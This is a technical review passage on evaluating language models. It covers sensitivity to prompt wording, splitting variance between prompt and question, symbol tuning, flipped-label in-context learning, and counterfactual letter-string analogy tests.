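The wording of an LLM judge's own prompt can also affect its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how well different models agree when they score the same items with the same judge prompt. It covers 50 such prompts and features such as length, choice of verb and the role given to the judge. None of these features explained the level of agreement better than a random grouping of the prompts. This makes it hard to pick a reliable judge prompt by its style, so an experimenter has to compare the verdicts with human ones, as Hua and colleagues did.

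### Typos, padding and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points of average accuracy each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Kind of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, deleted small words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
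| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Added text | a persona, an emotional appeal | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | new words or sentence structure | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Paraphrasing the prompt reduced performance only slightly for every model except GPT-5. Hua and colleagues used paraphrased templates and did not test typos or padding, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest that most models handle a cleanly reworded prompt well on average. The larger losses in the table come from changes that only one of the studies tested.

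The small loss from paraphrases may understate the effect of rewording. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have made the questions easier by using more standard language. The typos, however, were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of getting one.

GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. It ran with minimal reasoning, and its accuracy on the unchanged questions was 74.0%, below the 81.5% of the much smaller Qwen3-32B. It lost 3.7 points when only extra spaces were added around punctuation, and between 4 and 6 points with any persona, emotional appeal or paraphrase. These changes are so different that the similar losses may have a common cause unrelated to wording, such as a difference in how those runs went. The experimenters ran each version of a prompt only once, so we can't tell from their data. The 95% interval for the paraphrase loss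 runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, which suggests that the loss varied greatly between benchmarks.

Scoring may explain some of the other losses. The scoring program read an answer only if the model put it inside a particular tag. When the prompt included solved examples and had quotation marks around it, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, far below the 25% or so expected from guessing on four-option questions. This suggests that the program found no answer in many of the responses.

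A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 left out every question for which the program couldn't extract an answer. Typos, deleted small words and extra spaces then lowered the model's score by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the same three changes in the main results. The two averages weight the benchmarks differently, so failed extractions may not explain the whole difference. Letting the model write out its reasoning reduced the loss only slightly more, to 2.4 points.

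A change that is harmless in an ordinary question can break a programming task. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model had copied damaged words such as "numbe r" into its code, which then failed to run. The lower score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model understood the problems.

The headline result on rankings is that a single change altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. This covers only the six open models, and a swap between two neighbours is enough to count. The rank correlation for K models is

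ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where d is the number of places that a model moves. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives ρ = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Paraphrases gave average correlations between 0.84 and 0.89, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.67 and 0.63, which is a much larger disturbance. A buyer choosing between two models with close scores should therefore test both under several prompts, but one with a clear favourite has less reason to worry about clean rewording.

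### Splitting the variance into question and prompt

A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others, and partly because the same question gets different results under different prompts. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources of variation. Suppose a model answers four questions under four prompts, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Share right | Variance |
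|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

Write pᵢ for the share of prompts under which the model gets question i right, and p̄ for the average of these shares. A list of ones and zeros with average p has variance p(1 − p). The prompt part is the average of this variance within each question:

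V_prompt = mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) = p̄ − mean(pᵢ²)

The question part is the variance of the shares themselves:

V_item = mean(pᵢ²) − p̄²

When we add the two parts, the mean(pᵢ²) terms cancel and leave p̄ − p̄², or p̄(1 − p̄), which is the variance of all the results taken together.

In the example, the model is right in 9 of 16 cases, so p̄ is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The prompt part is (0 + 0.1875 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.109, and the question part is the remaining 0.137. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total, 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%. For a model tested on several benchmarks, the experimenters add up the prompt parts and the totals separately, then divide the first sum by the second.

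They found that the prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Brittleness is a ratio, so it can mislead when accuracy isn't reported with it. If a model fails one question in the table under one prompt and gets everything else right, its accuracy is 94% but its brittleness is 80%. That one failure creates very little variance, but most of it is attributed to the prompt.

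Brittleness was above 50% on both MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models already know most of what these tests cover, so they now differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU. On GPQA, however, a model may often be close to guessing, and any small change to the prompt can change a guess. A model that guessed every answer afresh for each of many prompts would have a brittleness close to 100%. The accuracy on each benchmark would help to tell these explanations apart.

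Chance variation between runs also counts as a prompt effect here. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the wording, four prompts might well give 1010. The full derivation has a third term for differences between runs of the same prompt, which the experimenters assume is negligible when a model's output is almost deterministic. They ran each prompt only once and so could not estimate this term separately, which is why they describe the prompt part as an upper limit. A simple control would be to run the original prompt as many times as there are versions and compute the variance within each question in the same way. The prompt effect would then be the amount by which the variance across versions exceeds this baseline.

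Harsher changes to the prompt also raise the brittleness score, so we can compare scores between models tested on the same set of changes, but not between studies that used different sets.

### Bad templates or bad combinations

In the table above, prompt 1 gets 75% of the questions right and prompt 4 gets 25%, so prompt 4 looks like a bad prompt. If the results for question 3 had been 0011 instead of 1100, each question would be just as unstable and the brittleness would still be 44%. But prompt 3 would score 75% and the other three 50%, so the gap between the best and worst prompts would be half as large.

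Sadrieh measures this difference with an interaction fraction:

1 − (gap between best and worst template over the dataset) / (average gap for a single question)

In the original table, both gaps are 0.5 and the fraction is zero, because the same prompts are best and worst throughout. After the change, the fraction is 1 − 0.25/0.5, or 50%. Across 11 datasets and four trained models, it averaged 54%, so comparing only the templates' average scores misses, on average, more than half of the instability. The fraction was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, because a few templates did badly on almost every question.

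*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes three measures that show this. Strict accuracy counts a question only if the model gets it right under every wording, expected accuracy is the average accuracy across the wordings, and the third counts a question if the model gets it right under at least one wording. For the four questions above, the three measures are 25%, 56% and 75%.

Lucky guesses inflate the last figure, which is meant to measure latent ability, just as they inflate a score that counts the best of several attempts. With 12 wordings, random guessing among four options would score 97%. Strict accuracy is the safer figure for someone who needs to rely on every answer.

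### How many versions to run

The number of prompt versions needed depends on the measure. About a dozen may be enough to estimate the standard deviation of the accuracy. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same standard deviation and rank correlation on ARC-Challenge as more than 100 did.

The gap between the best and worst scores grows as an experimenter tests more versions of a prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations with 5 versions, 3.3 with 12 and 5.0 with 100. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the number of versions, and a gap from 10 layouts is not comparable with one from 300.

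The share of questions with the same result under every version cannot rise as more versions are added. In the table, prompts 1 and 2 agree on all four questions, prompts 1 to 3 agree on three, and all four prompts agree on two. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that real models' consistency also kept falling as the number of paraphrases rose from zero to five. Hua's 73% was measured with 12 templates and would probably be lower with 50.

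An evaluator can find the best and worst of hundreds of layouts without running every question with each one. Sclar and colleagues tried each layout on small batches of questions and spent more of their budget on those that looked most likely to be the best. They then searched for the worst in the same way. This let them search 320 layouts with GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task on average.

Evaluations should also report changes in scores separately from changes in rankings, because a rewording that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves the rank correlation at 1. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, compares its original prompt with five rewordings and gives both the rank correlation and the average change in score. Mistral Large 4 scored lowest with the original prompt, at 5.16, and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings.

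For a general check, a dozen clean rewordings, a set of layout changes and a set of mild typos would cover the main kinds of change described here. Pooling the results would hide the difference between a model that handles rewording well and one that copes with typos.

### Training on many templates

If a model learns each task from several differently worded prompts, it might learn to ignore the wording. To test this, Sadrieh fine-tuned two small models and two with 8 billion weights on 48 datasets, then evaluated them on 11 datasets with unseen tasks and templates. Some models were trained on one template per dataset, and others on all the suitable templates in random order.

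Training on several templates raised the average score on new tasks by 1.4 to 4.1 points over the average for a single template. More templates helped, but each extra one added less. It was hard to get the same benefit by choosing one good template, because two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. The models trained on several templates also trained for several times as many steps, which may account for some of the gain, although early trials with longer training had shown no improvement.

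Individual answers did not become reliably more stable. Sadrieh measured stability by the variance of each question's score across templates, leaving out questions that the model never solved. Questions that are always wrong, like question 4 in the table, have zero variance, so including them would make a model look more robust the more of them it had.

Sadrieh suggests that the templates interfere with each other during training. Different wordings of the same example may push a weight in opposite directions. In one small model, this happened for 57% of the weights, and averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of their size. Two new methods find the stronger direction for each weight and average only the changes in that direction. They roughly halved the variance per question on the two small models. The larger models showed no such advantage, perhaps because Sadrieh trained those with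 LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Another method penalises a model for giving different outputs to different wordings. It made the two Llama models' outputs more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates remained between 34% and 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

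The scoring method also affects these figures. The main measure, Rouge-L, counts how much of the reference answer's word sequence appears in the response, so a correct answer in different words can score lower. When Sadrieh took the option with the highest probability, the gap between templates shrank for every model. In Hua's multiple-choice tests, however, scoring by probability was the unstable method. Neither method can be assumed neutral, so a claim that a model is robust to prompt changes is stronger if it holds under both.

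A model trained on a single prompt template can also keep its gain when the prompt is reworded. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained models to produce random numbers that follow a named probability distribution. Every training prompt used the same sentence, and only the distribution and its parameters changed. They tested four rewordings and measured how far the models' numbers were from the target distribution. Each of the two kinds of fine-tuned model was closer to the target with its worst rewording than the base model was with its best.

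This comparison rules out the possibility that the gain depends on the training sentence, at least for the wordings tested. It does not show that the fine-tuned models do equally well with all of them. It is also demanding, so a model with a real but modest gain can fail it. Sadrieh's training on several templates raised the average by a few points, but the gap between the best and worst templates was more than 20 points in the Llama models, so the worst template after training would still score below the best one before it.

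## Replacing meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols

A reworded prompt usually still reveals the task. If its examples are reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model can label a new review correctly from those two words alone, because its pretraining data included many reviews. An instruction such as "classify the sentiment" makes the examples even less necessary. A high score on such a prompt is therefore weak evidence of in-context learning, since the model may have learned nothing from the examples. To test whether it learned from them, experimenters keep the reviews and change the labels.

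### One prompt with four sets of labels

The prompt below has four examples and a final sentence for the model to label. Gao and Gao (2026) use three of these sentences in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. The last row gives the answer that counts as correct.

| Sentence | Normal | Arbitrary | Random | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter rude | negative | bar | positive | positive |
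| A gorgeous evening with old friends | positive | foo | positive | negative |
| The film dragged on for three hours | negative | bar | negative | positive |
| The best bread in town | positive | foo | negative | negative |
| I would not go back to that place | negative | bar | negative | positive |

When the labels are meaningful words, a model may answer correctly by relying on what those words mean, and it may answer incorrectly only because it can't judge sentiment.

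With arbitrary labels, the model has to infer which property of the sentences matters and which symbol marks each value of that property. After two examples, "bar" could mark complaints or sentences about food. The bread example rules out food. None of the four examples rules out length, because both "bar" sentences are longer than both "foo" sentences, and the query is long too. A short complaint would be a better query because the two remaining properties would then predict different labels. A high score over many such queries shows that the model inferred the mapping from the prompt, but not that it learned what a complaint is from four examples, because it could already recognise complaints. A score near 50% means that it failed to infer either the property or the mapping.

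Random labels leave no rule to learn, and answers are still scored by the labels' usual meaning. If accuracy falls, the way the examples pair labels with sentences matters; otherwise, the model is relying on the label words themselves. Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels barely reduced accuracy. But Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that accuracy depended strongly on the share of correct labels in models with about a billion weights.

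Flipped labels consistently reverse the usual meanings, so a model that follows them calls a complaint "positive". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) keeps the original answer key, so a model that follows the flip perfectly scores 0%, and one that follows it but is only 80% accurate with normal labels scores 20%. Other studies flip the key as well, so these scores become 100% and 80%. Under either key, a score of 50% is hard to interpret, because the model may be guessing or following the examples on half of the questions.

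### Symbol tuning

Symbol tuning is supervised fine-tuning on prompts whose labels have been replaced with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They reasoned that a model can succeed on such prompts only by using the examples, so training on these prompts should make it better at learning from examples in general.

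The researchers took 22 public classification datasets and built prompts with 2 to 10 examples per class and no instruction. They replaced the labels with symbols from a pool of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and unrelated words. They then trained versions of Flan-PaLM on these prompts. Flan-PaLM is a Google model that had already been instruction-tuned, meaning fine-tuned on tasks stated as instructions. To test the models on new tasks and new symbols, they used 11 datasets that neither stage of training had included, with four examples per class and symbols from a separate pool of about 270,000.

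The table gives average accuracy on the 11 tasks before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%, because some tasks have more than two classes.

| Model | Meaningful labels, instruction | Meaningful labels, no instruction | Symbols, instruction | Symbols, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
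| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, replacing the labels with symbols lowered the 62B model's accuracy by 17.3 points, even when the instruction stated the task. After tuning, the drop was 4.1 points. When the prompt includes an instruction, the model only has to infer which symbol stands for which class. Without one, it must also infer the classes, and the tuned model's accuracy was only 60.3%. Symbol tuning seems to have helped more with matching symbols to known classes than with inferring the classes. When the labels were meaningful, tuning raised the 62B model's accuracy by only about a point. A gain of that size could be chance, because the test has at most 1,100 questions, which gives each average a standard error of roughly 1.4 points.

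After tuning, the smallest model, 8B, lost 6.3 points in the ordinary setting, with meaningful labels and an instruction. Wei and colleagues suggest that it overfitted and so overrode its prior knowledge. The table supports this, because the tuned model with an instruction scored 57.6% with meaningful labels and 58.2% with symbols, so the meaning of the labels apparently no longer helped it. Testing it only with symbols would have shown a gain of 15.8 points and missed the loss.

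Wei and colleagues also tested whether the skill extended beyond classification. In the list-function tasks, the model sees four pairs of lists that show the same change, such as removing the last element, and has to apply it to a new list. Symbol tuning had included no numerical or algorithmic data, yet average accuracy on 20 of these tasks rose by 18.2 points for the 8B model, 11.1 for the 62B model and 3.6 for the 540B model. On short puzzles with strings of zeros and ones, the gains were 15.3, 15.3 and 4.7 points. This is out-of-distribution extension, since the answers are whole lists or strings rather than one of a few labels. Some of the improvement may be format gain, because a model trained to copy the form of the demonstrated answers is more likely to reply with a bare list.

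Flipped labels were also absent from the tuning data. When the labels were flipped, the instruction-tuned models scored far below chance because they kept answering by the labels' usual meanings. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8B model, 33.7 for the 62B model and 34.0 for the 540B model. The average was still close to chance, although the symbol-tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on a few datasets. These models had largely stopped answering by the usual meanings but did not reliably follow the new rule.

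Newer models match the ordinary scores without symbol tuning. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) ran the same 11 tasks on Gemma-2 27B, a twentieth the size of the largest Flan-PaLM. With up to 20 examples in the prompt, it scored 82.5%, against 82.2% for Flan-PaLM-540B before symbol tuning and 84.4% after. Fine-tuning Gemma on few-shot prompts from each task raised its score to 86.4%, but that model had trained on the task it was tested on, so the figure doesn't measure performance on new tasks. Bornschein and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a navigation task with flipped answers. Their scores improved considerably when the prompt stated that all answers were flipped.

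### Flipped labels in small and large models

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, the first large comparison, found that larger models were more likely to follow flipped labels. As the share of flipped examples rose to 100%, large models' accuracy measured against the original labels fell below chance, while small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same trend with 16 examples per prompt, in models with and without instruction tuning.

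A flat score doesn't mean that a small model ignores the examples. Gao and Gao separated the influence of the examples from that of the label words. They measured a margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, for the same prompt with normal and with flipped labels. If R is the part that follows the examples and P the part that follows the words' meaning, then

margin with normal labels = R + P

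margin with flipped labels = R − P

so R is half the sum of the two margins and P half their difference. They used 12 examples per prompt, no instruction, and four models from one family, Qwen3.

| Model | Normal margin | Flipped margin | R | P | Margin with foo/bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
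| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

The smallest model has a flipped margin of about zero because the examples and the word meanings affect its answers equally strongly in opposite directions. In the 8B model the examples have the stronger effect, and the flipped answer is on average nearly three times as probable as the usual one. An instruction-tuned version of the 4B model had a flipped margin of 0.55, not far from the base model's 0.35, but R and P had grown to 7.30 and 6.75, a change that the flipped margin alone would not be enough to detect.

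In every model, R is also larger than the margin with "foo" and "bar", so the examples have more effect when the labels are familiar words. A weak result with arbitrary symbols may therefore understate how well the model learns from examples with ordinary labels.

### An override rate of exactly zero

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) makes the much stronger claim that, for small models, a few examples cannot redefine what a label means. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition for eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights, tested on eight tasks.

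Write y* for the true label of a sentence and φ(y*) for the label that the flipped examples call for. The override rate is then

P(answer = y* and answer = φ(y*))

For sentiment, φ swaps the two labels. In the tasks with three or four classes, it moves each label to the next in a cycle. Because φ changes every label, no single answer can equal both y* and φ(y*). The rate is therefore zero by definition, whether a model ignores the examples, follows the flip perfectly or answers at random.

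The abstract describes the override rate as correctness under the flipped meanings, which would be P(answer = φ(y*)). The paper reports this probability separately as prompt alignment. In two-class tasks, readers can also calculate prompt alignment from the accuracy, because every readable answer is either the true label or the flipped one. On the film-review test SST-2, for example, after eight flipped examples the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped label the other 52.6%.

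To judge such a figure we need to know how accurate the model is with normal examples. Call that accuracy a. A model that ignored the flip would give the flipped label only when it made a mistake, a share of 1 − a, and one that followed it completely would do so with a share of a. If the observed share is f, the model has gone

(f − (1 − a)) / (a − (1 − a))

of the way to a full flip. For five of the models on SST-2, Krishna Kumar's figures give these results.

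| Model | Accuracy, 8 normal examples (%) | Flipped label given, 8 flipped examples (%) | Share of a full flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 62.6 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 52.6 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 47.9 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 37.0 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 18.4 | 11 |

The flipped examples changed the models' answers, but by very different amounts. The base Llama gave the flipped label 33.6% of the time after four examples and 62.6% after eight. Eight was the largest number tested, so there is no sign that it had reached its limit. Every prompt began with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, and a model that called a bad review negative was following that instruction. The test therefore measures how a model handles a conflict between the instruction and the examples,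 as well as what it can learn.

Krishna Kumar's results support a weaker claim, that eight flipped examples rarely produce a complete flip in models of this size. The best evidence comes from the four-way news task, where the instruction-tuned Llama gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the topic that the examples called for 20.8% of the time, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The remaining 35.3% of answers were neither. With more than two classes, then, low accuracy on the original labels doesn't show that a model followed the new rule. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), an audit of how models label text, avoids this problem by separately counting answers that fit the supplied definition, answers that fit the original meaning, other labels and invalid replies.

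Other studies also found that small models can learn flipped labels to some extent. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels in both the examples and the answer key on 16 datasets, and all seven of their billion-weight models scored higher with examples than without. Models score low without examples because they give the usual answer, which is wrong under the flipped key, so a model can improve and still be far from flipping labels reliably. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model learned to flip three financial-sentiment labels but needed many more examples than it did to take on a persona.

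Adding examples to the prompt may not make up for the loss of meaningful labels on every task. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than normal ones but faster than flipped ones. Accuracy on flipped labels rose well above chance and then stalled. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, inverted and meaningless labels were no longer a disadvantage in two-class tasks with 32 or more examples. With many classes, models kept doing worse with meaningless labels than with meaningful ones, however many examples the prompt held.

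### Picking up the labels without the rule

A model can also learn which labels are in use without learning when to use them. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with eight short animal descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each labelled "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", the models labelled a new description of a dog correctly at most 12% of the time. With balanced labels, they did so between 51% and 86% of the time.

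The contrast is less dramatic than it looks for the smaller models, because Llama-3.2-1B scored only 51% with balanced labels, about what guessing would give. It is convincing for Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. But eight identical labels are also reasonable evidence for the rule "always answer cat", so this prompt has the same fault as the one in which sentence length fitted the labels. The order of the examples also mattered, since one correct "dog" example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first.

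Liu then labelled the descriptions at random with five nonsense words. Four models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that nonsense labels give no information about the task, so a model that reasoned about it would return to the ordinary word. Liu concludes that the models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. That conclusion fits the data, but the behaviour isn't clearly a mistake, because every answer in the prompt was a nonsense word and a person would probably expect another one.

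Answering with "foo" or "bar" in a test with arbitrary symbols shows only that a model has picked up the vocabulary. The evidence of learning is how accurately it chooses between them. The prompt should therefore contain equal numbers of each label in mixed order, and the queries should come from both classes. Liu's models had at most 8 billion weights and no instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned Llama still had a gap of 18 points between balanced and uniform labels in its normal chat format, while a similar Qwen model showed the reverse pattern.

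### Memorised test data and rare symbols

Examples may also help a model recall a dataset it was trained on. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4 the first part of items from four public datasets and asked it to write the rest. Without examples, it reproduced 11 to 16.5% of the items exactly or almost exactly. With 25 or 50 other items in the prompt, it reproduced 18 to 63.5%, and with 100 or 200, up to 75%. Most of the increase came from the text of the examples, not their labels. Where examples improved GPT-4's accuracy on the actual task, accuracy and memorisation rose together. This is only a correlation, but it is another reason to distrust few-shot gains on public data.

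Replacing labels with arbitrary symbols only partly solves the problem of memorisation. A model that has memorised a review as "negative" still has to learn from the prompt that negative reviews are called "bar", but it can then label the review from memory. The test therefore shows that the model learned the mapping. Showing that it can judge sentiment without relying on memory requires reviews it has not seen before.

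Memorisation can't explain everything that models do with examples. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested the Pythia family of open models on patterns of random tokens that were very unlikely to have occurred in pretraining. The models could continue these patterns, but were less accurate when the tokens were rare. A procedure that treated symbols as pure placeholders would work equally well with any tokens, so Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither mere recall nor a fully symbolic algorithm. An evaluator should therefore try several pairs of symbols. In Gao and Gao's experiments, the 8B model had a larger margin with "foo" and "bar" (2.43) than with the rarer "zorp" and "quil" (1.88), but the 0.6B model had a smaller margin with "foo" and "bar" (0.32) than with "zorp" and "quil" (0.62).

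### Current models and stated definitions

The recent experiments with flipped examples by Gao and Gao, Krishna Kumar, and Wang and colleagues used models with at most 12 billion weights. The closest evidence for the strongest current models comes from a simpler task, in which the prompt states the new meaning, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) includes questions that redefine familiar symbols. One prompt defines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. In 2023, every family of models scored above chance at its smallest size, but more than half scored at or below chance at their largest, apparently because larger models were more likely to use the usual meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested current models on 1,244 of these questions. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra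 on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so their answers depended on the redefinition.

The old failure has therefore almost disappeared in the best models, but some other current models still show it. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found a similar inconsistency when they swapped the definitions of labels. Models often used the learned meaning of a label instead of the definition supplied, especially in general tasks, and made better use of definitions in specialised tasks.

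Wu and Xiao also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked about passages that used the terms without defining them. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. A model can't tell from a familiar word alone that its meaning has changed, so it is more likely to answer from the usual meaning. Adding the definition from the source raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy across all three kinds of word from 69.9% to 96.6%. When the model wrote a definition from its own knowledge, accuracy was 70.8%.

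## Telling a learned rule from token statistics and missing skills

Labels such as "foo" and "bar" change only the names of the answers, but new symbols in a reasoning problem can also change how hard the problem is. A model that fails with new symbols may have relied on the familiar ones, or it may have learned the rule but lack another skill that the new version requires. A model that succeeds may still be using an unintended rule that gives the right answer.

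### One analogy in two alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change into another and must change a third string in the same way. The permuted version of the test gives the solver a new order for all 26 letters, including the sequences b f z t n and p d i c s.

| | Normal alphabet | Permuted alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | b f z t → b f z n |
| Question | i j k l → ? | p d i c → ? |
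| Intended answer | i j k m | p d i s |
| Answer if the rule is "copy the example's new last letter" | i j k e | p d i n |
| Answer if the solver keeps the normal order | i j k m | p d i d |

In both columns the last letter moves one place forward. In the new order n follows t and s follows c, so the intended answer is p d i s. The answer p d i n also fits the example, although the usual scoring counts it as an error. A solver who answers p d i d moves the last letter forward but uses the order of the familiar alphabet.

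The dispute over these problems began in 2023, when the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types better than the average student. They concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy. Critics replied that GPT-3's training data might have included similar problems, and they tested this by changing the alphabet.

### What happened when the alphabet changed

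Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 and 121 students problems that combined the permuted alphabet with steps of two places. The students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It scored roughly the same as before on the other two, which were removing a repeated letter and sorting. In both of these, the answer contains only letters already in the question.

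Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, permuted between 2 and 20 letters and made up alphabets of non-letter symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People's scores hardly depended on the alphabet, while the models' scores fell, most of all with the non-letter symbols. The contrast was much weaker on harder problems, where the third string also differed from the example in some other way, such as having every letter doubled. People averaged 35.8% on these and GPT-3 33.3%, though GPT-3's average leaves out the symbol alphabets, on which people did badly.

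Lewis and Mitchell also ran a *comprehension check*, a question that isolates one of the skills a problem requires. They gave the models each new alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. In alphabets with moved letters, GPT-4 named the next letter every time and the previous one 97% of the time. In alphabets made of symbols, it made no mistakes. GPT-4 could therefore read the new alphabets, so its failures on the analogies need another explanation. GPT-3.5 found the previous letter only 75% of the time in alphabets with moved letters, so some of its failures may have come from misreading the alphabet.

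In a sample of wrong answers, the GPT models sometimes used the normal alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which very few people did. This is some direct evidence that the models relied on familiar sequences.

In another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests, solvers had to fill the empty cell in a three-by-three grid of digits. Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols lowered GPT-4's score only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and people's from 71.5% to 70.4%. The symbol version left out the problems in which digits rise or fall in steps, because the symbols had no order. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner lowered GPT-4's score much more, to 47.7%, although it had located the empty cell correctly in all nine comprehension checks. People scored 77.1% with the cell moved.

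### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the permuted problems also test counting, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. Language models were known to count badly, so the researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

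In one of their problems, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. Without being told to use code or pay attention to positions, GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up the positions of the letters, counting from zero. The positions were 12, 13, 14, 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14, 17 for the second. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves two places and correctly answered k w b t.

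GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could use code, but scored 21.7% without it. The code-writing version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so it is unlikely that some other feature of that version caused the improvement. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped, but it still did much worse than people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

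The average hides large differences between problem types. In the preprint of the same reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) classify the 50 errors that GPT-4 made on 120 problems when it could use code, which implies a score of 58%. By their count, it failed all 20 problems that asked it to repair a faulty sequence and 14 of the 20 sorting problems, but solved 64 of the other 80. In 16 of the 20 failed repairs, it followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Nine of its other errors came from a single problem type with steps of two places, where it wrongly assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it.

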